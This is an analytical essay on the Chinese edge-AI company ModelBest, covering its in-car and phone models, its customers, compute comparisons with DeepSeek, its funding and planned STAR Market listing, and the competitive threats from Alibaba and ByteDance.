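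Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. A lab that waits 12 months can therefore match an old result with about a sixth of the compute, and one that waits 18 months needs about a fifteenth. DeepSeek uses a twentieth. On these figures, most of its apparent efficiency comes from arriving later, when everyone's methods have improved, and its own advantage is a factor of between 1.4 and 3.3. That advantage would be smaller if the leaders had less computing power when they built the models that DeepSeek now matches.

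The same calculation suggests that the target would be very hard to reach. To be only three to six months behind with a twentieth of the compute, DeepSeek would have to be 8 to 13 times as efficient as the leaders. It would probably need many more chips instead. This is consistent with the minutes, in which Liang considered Huawei's newest large system comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and said the main constraint was how many Huawei could make.

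Liang said that the largest models now use roughly 800 billion parameters per token, about ten times as many as China's best, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on computing power. This is puzzling, because an 800-billion-parameter run on the same amount of text as V3 would cost about 22 times as much as V3's, or $120 million at the same chip rental price, and would take 20,000 chips about four months. Unless the minutes are wrong, Liang must have been counting much more than that: more text, longer reinforcement learning, failed experiments, and perhaps the chips needed to serve the model to customers. If he was, his claim is a useful corrective to the $5.6 million figure that his own company published.

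Others estimate a smaller gap. Chi Zhang, a manager at Alibaba's cloud business, told a Shenzhen conference that China was only "100 days behind" in leading models, according to South China Morning Post (2026), which Alibaba owns. When an EO interviewer put the usual estimate at 6 to 12 months, the investor and AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee replied that most breakthroughs still come from the United States, and that Chinese teams are very good at mastering them quickly and running them more efficiently. His description fits the sum above, since it is easier to be efficient at something once another lab has spent the money to find out that it works.

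### Where Li places China

Li's answer is to compete in a different area. At the Beijing motor show in April 2026, he told Li Wenyao that cloud models were heading for the digital world and edge models for the physical one. He developed this idea in an August letter to ModelBest's staff, which he sent jointly with Liu and other co-founders (ITBear, 2026). They divide intelligence into three tiers (super, cloud and edge) and call edge the main battlefield. They write that China has the world's most complete manufacturing system and largest device market, and that ModelBest does not aim to be China's OpenAI or Anthropic.

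There are good reasons not to race on the leaders' terms. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly described the two countries as running parallel races shaped by different costs and markets. Chi Zhang also thought that China's greatest advantage lay in applications, because it has so many engineers and entrepreneurs. If the minutes are accurate, Liang disagrees, since he attributed the gap in applications to computing power as well. He also put AI with a body last on his path to human-level AI, after reasoning, agents, continuous learning and systems that improve themselves. If he is right about the order, whoever leads in the earlier stages will start on robots with much better models, and ModelBest will have to compete with them.

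The weakest step in the letter's argument is the inference from the devices' total computing power to their strategic importance. The total is large. ModelBest's in-car computer with Intel has about one eleventh of an H100's peak speed. China builds more than 30 million vehicles a year, and if every one had such a computer, one year's production would match about 2.7 million H100s in peak speed. That is about the number the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to have in overseas data centres by the end of 2027.

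But 30 million cars can't be used as a data centre. The chips that trained V3 exchanged data between machines at up to 50 gigabytes a second, while a car with a good mobile connection might manage 0.01. Most cars are also parked most of the time, when computing would drain their batteries. Their combined computing power is useful for running many small models for many people, but it can't train a large model or run a lab's experiments. As a measure of national strength in AI, it is therefore a better guide to how many people can use AI than to how much computing power is available to develop it.

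Customers could still matter strategically if serving them made the models better. Search engines and social networks improved by learning from what their users did. ModelBest has made this harder for itself, because one of its main selling points is that the data never leaves the car. It could learn from test vehicles or from drivers who agree to share their data, but not from every passenger by default.

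Li's division of labour also leaves the harder work to the cloud. In April he compared the edge model to a car's cerebellum, which handles fast reactions, and the cloud model to its brain, which handles deep thought. That is a sensible way to design a car, but if the deep thought still happens in the data centre, the company with the best data centre keeps control of the most valuable part of the product.

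A foreign government can't easily switch off a model that is already running in a car, but it can restrict the next shipment of chips. Li Wenyao listed platforms from Qualcomm, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American, and Taiwan's MediaTek among those running ModelBest's models. Lei Shengtao said that ModelBest was also working with Chinese chipmakers to sell its cockpit system abroad. Until Chinese chips are common in cars, China's lead in making devices will depend partly on American processors, much as its large models do.

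## How ModelBest competes with richer Chinese companies

ModelBest has far less money than Alibaba or ByteDance, so Li has chosen not to compete for chatbot users. The company sells to makers of cars, phones and robots, and works with as many of them as it can. It publishes its models' weights so that these companies' engineers can try the models before buying anything.

### Why ModelBest gave up on chatbots

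Co-founder Zeng Guoyang told Beijing Youth Daily in August 2026 that ModelBest's early cloud models burned money and had no clear business model, so the company began moving to edge models in the second half of 2023. The first MiniCPM began as a small trial during work on a bigger model and turned out much better than the team expected. Zeng didn't mention export controls. That suggests a shortage of money pushed ModelBest towards small models more than a shortage of chips did, though a founder's recollection three years later isn't strong evidence.

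ByteDance's chatbot Doubao shows how much computing power the other route takes. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that Doubao has over 382 million monthly users and handles 180 trillion tokens a day. At two operations per parameter per token, even a model using 10 billion parameters per token would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to handle one day of that traffic, slightly more than DeepSeek used for the whole V3 training run.

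### Selling to device makers

In a June 2026 group interview carried by 网易, *对话面壁CEO李大海* (2026), Li described ModelBest as "infrastructure" for edge models. The company releases base models for developers, works directly with manufacturers that ship devices in large numbers, and is exploring AI hardware of its own. In Huang Hai's *WAIC大咖说* (2026), an interview from a Shanghai conference in July, Li says he chooses partners by asking whether they really need an edge model, whether ModelBest can repeat the work at scale, and whether it can make a profit.

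A supplier like this does best if it stays neutral, since Geely has little reason to buy cockpit software from a company tied to Changan. ModelBest has no controlling shareholder, and its largest shareholder owns 16.45%. But its investors include Huawei's investment arm Hubble and the rival model developer Zhipu, according to 中国基金报's *知名AI独角兽面壁智能，启动IPO* (2026). Huawei sells phones, chips and car software, so it competes with many of the companies ModelBest wants as customers. Li's hardware plans could cause more trouble than these minority stakes, because if ModelBest starts selling a device, every manufacturer of similar devices will have to consider whether it is buying from a competitor.

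Li told reporters in June that publishing the weights is a very efficient way to reach potential customers. An engineer can test an open-weight model cheaply and take solid results to a sceptical boss, which makes a sale more likely. Asked whether this trains up competitors, Li said it has some effect but not a substantial one, because ModelBest's real strengths lie in what it doesn't publish.

The MiniCPM models have reached a lot of developers. CnTechPost's *AI firm ModelBest raises multi-million yuan round led by China Telecom* (2026) put downloads at 24 million in February. On 12 August, 中国基金报 put them at over 43 million, while 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026) put them at over 38 million. Downloads don't measure sales, because one developer's software may download the same model hundreds of times, and a carmaker that puts it into 100,000 cars may need to download it only once.

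### The car as the main example

Cars are ModelBest's fastest-growing business and the clearest case for an edge model. In an April interview with Li Wenyao, Li Dahai argued that a car needs privacy, quick responses and reliability more than any other device in the physical world.

The reliability argument is strongest in newer cars. As Zeng pointed out, many manufacturers have replaced physical buttons with a screen and a voice assistant. If that assistant depends entirely on the cloud, the windows, doors and air conditioning may stop responding in an underground car park. Reliability alone doesn't require a language model, since buttons and simple voice commands also work without a signal. ModelBest adds the ability to work out offline what a vague request means, or to act before anyone asks.

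Speed is a more complicated advantage. ModelBest promises responses within 100 milliseconds for jobs inside the car, but its chief operating officer, Lei Shengtao, acknowledged that customers ask why a large model takes 0.8 seconds to recognise something when an older, more specialised network took 0.5. To write each token, a device usually has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. For an eight-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 gigabytes, this takes 40 milliseconds if the memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second. The model can write two tokens within the promised time, which is enough to trigger a command but not to answer a question. A one-billion-parameter model could write about twenty. For a long answer, a data centre with much faster memory may well finish first, even after the delay on the mobile network.

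Privacy matters more as the assistant learns more about the people in the car. ModelBest's SuperMate system watches for a tired driver or a child doing something dangerous in the back seat. Lei said it also stores behaviour patterns in the car, which it uses to dim the lights and play calming music when the driver looks exhausted. Many people would be uncomfortable sending these records to a carmaker's servers.

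A feature for handling collisions shows how Li divides work between the car and the cloud. After a crash, the model in the car spends 30 seconds to a minute checking fault data and camera images, assesses how serious the accident is, and gives the driver instructions, including which photographs to take. It then sends its findings to the driver's phone, and a larger model in the cloud estimates who was responsible and what the repairs will cost.

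This split seems sensible, because a driver who has just crashed needs the first instructions at once but can wait for the repair estimate. It also means that data about the accident leaves the car, so ModelBest's privacy promise is more convincing for everyday controls than for services that need the cloud. Qian Bingqin, ModelBest's head of product, said in August that cars with this feature would go on sale before the end of 2026.

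### Cars on the road, and Lei's two-year lead

ModelBest's models are already in production cars. Geely began selling the Galaxy M9 in September 2025 with an edge model that controls fog lights and windows and monitors children's safety. In October, Changan Mazda began delivering the EZ-60 with an agent that operates the car's on-screen software for the driver. By the April show, ModelBest had also won contracts with SAIC Volkswagen and GAC. In August, 智东西 listed Changan, SAIC and Geely as producing cars with ModelBest's software and expected several hundred thousand cars to have it in 2026.

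That last figure is a forecast for the year. If ModelBest reaches it, its models will be in roughly one to three per cent of the vehicles China builds in a year. That would be quick growth for a company that put its first edge model into a production car in autumn 2025, but most of the market would still be open to rivals.

Lei's claim that Chinese cockpits and driving systems are about two years ahead of foreign ones is part of the sales pitch for exports. He gave no measure or comparison, and he combined two different products. ModelBest's main car product is the cockpit assistant. Driving systems must meet much stricter safety requirements, and Li expects carmakers to keep separate teams for the two for some time. Chinese carmakers may well be ahead on cockpits, where they release new features quickly, but the lead would be mainly theirs, and ModelBest would benefit only where they chose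 its model. Li was more careful about exports, saying that ModelBest and its partners have to adapt the product to each country's language, roads and privacy rules.

### Phones are a harder market

On 15 July 2026 China's internet regulator published its first list of registered AI services that run on phones. One of the seven is Samsung's, which uses ModelBest's MiniCPM. Zheng Minfang reports in *面壁智能启动IPO辅导* that ModelBest's models have entered the supply chain for Samsung's flagship phones. Samsung is ModelBest's best-known customer, and a demanding one. But the registration applies to services in China, where Samsung has sold few phones for years, and no published figure shows how many handsets will carry the model.

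The rest of the list is less encouraging for ModelBest. Apple chose Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu, and a Nubia phone uses ByteDance's Doubao. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo registered services under their own names. 中国基金报 calls ModelBest the only large-model company on the list to supply an edge model. That can be true only if Alibaba and the others don't count as large-model companies or supply something other than an edge model.

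Li expects manufacturers to buy more of their models from outside suppliers over time. He told Huang that about 70% of self-driving technology now comes from outside suppliers and 30% from carmakers, and that phones may settle at a similar split. Zheng quotes a firmer version, in which outside suppliers will provide 70% of edge AI. The economic reasoning is sound, since a specialist can spread the cost of a model over many customers. But the largest phone makers sell enough handsets to spread that cost themselves, and Xiaomi increased its investment in its own MiMo models this year. Alibaba and ByteDance are also outside suppliers, so ModelBest could get very little of the 70% even if Li's forecast is right.

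Phones are also technically harder. Li named computing power, memory and energy use as the main obstacles, and said that a phone has a small battery and can't get as hot as a car's computer. He expects human-level AI to reach edge devices in three to five years, later than the cloud, because developers need more time to fit their models to each manufacturer's hardware.

### Funding and the planned listing

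ModelBest is no longer poor by ordinary standards. In December 2025 it raised tens of millions of dollars from investors including the CICC Porsche Fund, according to Pandaily's *ModelBest Raises Tens of Millions of Dollars to Advance Edge-Optimized Large Models* (2025). China Telecom led a round in February 2026, and state-backed funds and carmakers invested in a large round that closed on 15 July. Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market, First On-Device Large Model Stock Awaits Listing* (2026) puts the total raised in the first half of 2026 at over 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) and the company's valuation at over 20 billion yuan. The total probably includes the July money, because news outlets reported it only after that round had closed.

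DeepSeek's new funding of about $7.4 billion is roughly ten times what ModelBest raised. AI companies in Beijing together raised over 95 billion yuan in the same half-year, and ModelBest's share was about 5%. ModelBest isn't far ahead in its chosen field either. X Square Robot (2026), a Shenzhen company that builds robots and the models to run them, announced in June that investors had valued it at 20 billion yuan and that all four of China's major internet companies had backed it. ModelBest has the same valuation, and released its own model for robots in July (Yang Liang, 2026, *面壁智能启动IPO*).

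On 11 August ModelBest registered with Beijing's securities regulator to prepare for a stock market listing. Caixin Global expects it to use a route on Shanghai's STAR Market for unprofitable technology companies (*ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up*, 2026). Since June that route has been open to large-model developers that don't yet have substantial revenue, provided at least one of their products is in use at scale. A person close to the company told 财新网 that ModelBest planned to list by the end of the year (*端侧模型企业面壁智能启动IPO辅导 最新估值超200亿元*, 2026). It had apparently published no prospectus by early December.

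A prospectus would matter because ModelBest has published no revenue figures, and the fee it earns per car is unknown. If 300,000 cars carried its models and each brought in 200 yuan, the total would be 60 million yuan, or 0.3% of the company's valuation. Even at 2,000 yuan per car, it would be only 3%. Investors are therefore paying for future growth, which depends largely on a small number of manufacturers. Losing Geely or Samsung would hurt ModelBest far more than losing any one customer would hurt Alibaba.

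Li owns 5.9% of ModelBest, worth about 1.2 billion yuan on paper, so he has a personal stake in how investors see its prospects. He made his forecasts about phones and human-level edge AI weeks before the company began preparing to list. The forecasts may still be right, but his stake and their timing are reasons to give more weight to cars delivered than to predicted market shares.

### Can richer rivals copy it?

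Zeng says that ModelBest has no direct competitor in China for edge models in cars, because Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao mainly offer carmakers cloud services. That may be true today, but Alibaba already publishes small Qwen models that anyone can run on a device. In 新浪科技's *面壁智能CEO李大海：端侧AI将无处不在，云侧AI将无所不知* (2026), Li named Apple, Google, Tesla and SpaceX as companies putting resources into edge AI. He welcomes the competition. He told Huang that one company can explore only so many uses, and that more entrants will find the valuable ones sooner. This is a good argument for the industry, but less reassuring for ModelBest's shareholders, since a richer company could take over whatever use proves valuable.

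The most worrying possibility for ModelBest is that a rival gives away its own edge model. A carmaker that follows Li's division of labour between edge and cloud needs both kinds of model, and Alibaba or ByteDance could offer both for the price of the cloud model. ModelBest would then have to show that its edge model is good enough to justify a separate contract.

ModelBest argues that fitting a model to each device is difficult and hard to copy. Edge chips vary much more than data-centre chips, so engineers have to compress and tune the model for each one without losing too much accuracy, speed or battery life. Li says phone makers choose ModelBest partly because it works closely with chip companies, above all Qualcomm, with which it now designs models and chips together. He argues that a model has a huge advantage if it performs as well as another but uses much less power.

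This seems to me the best part of Li's case. A rival that downloads the weights doesn't get the months of work that went into making them run well on a particular car's computer, and a carmaker that has finished testing one system has little reason to replace it halfway through a car model's life. A much larger company may also decide that a few hundred thousand cars aren't worth the effort. But Qualcomm benefits when any developer's model runs well on its chips, so its help is unlikely to remain exclusive.

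Automation could weaken the advantage further. ModelBest's ForgeKernel took less than a day to write code that outperformed DeepSeek's on an Nvidia chip. If AI can tune software for a new chip that quickly, ModelBest can support many more devices with a small staff, but Alibaba can build a similar system and run it on far more computers.
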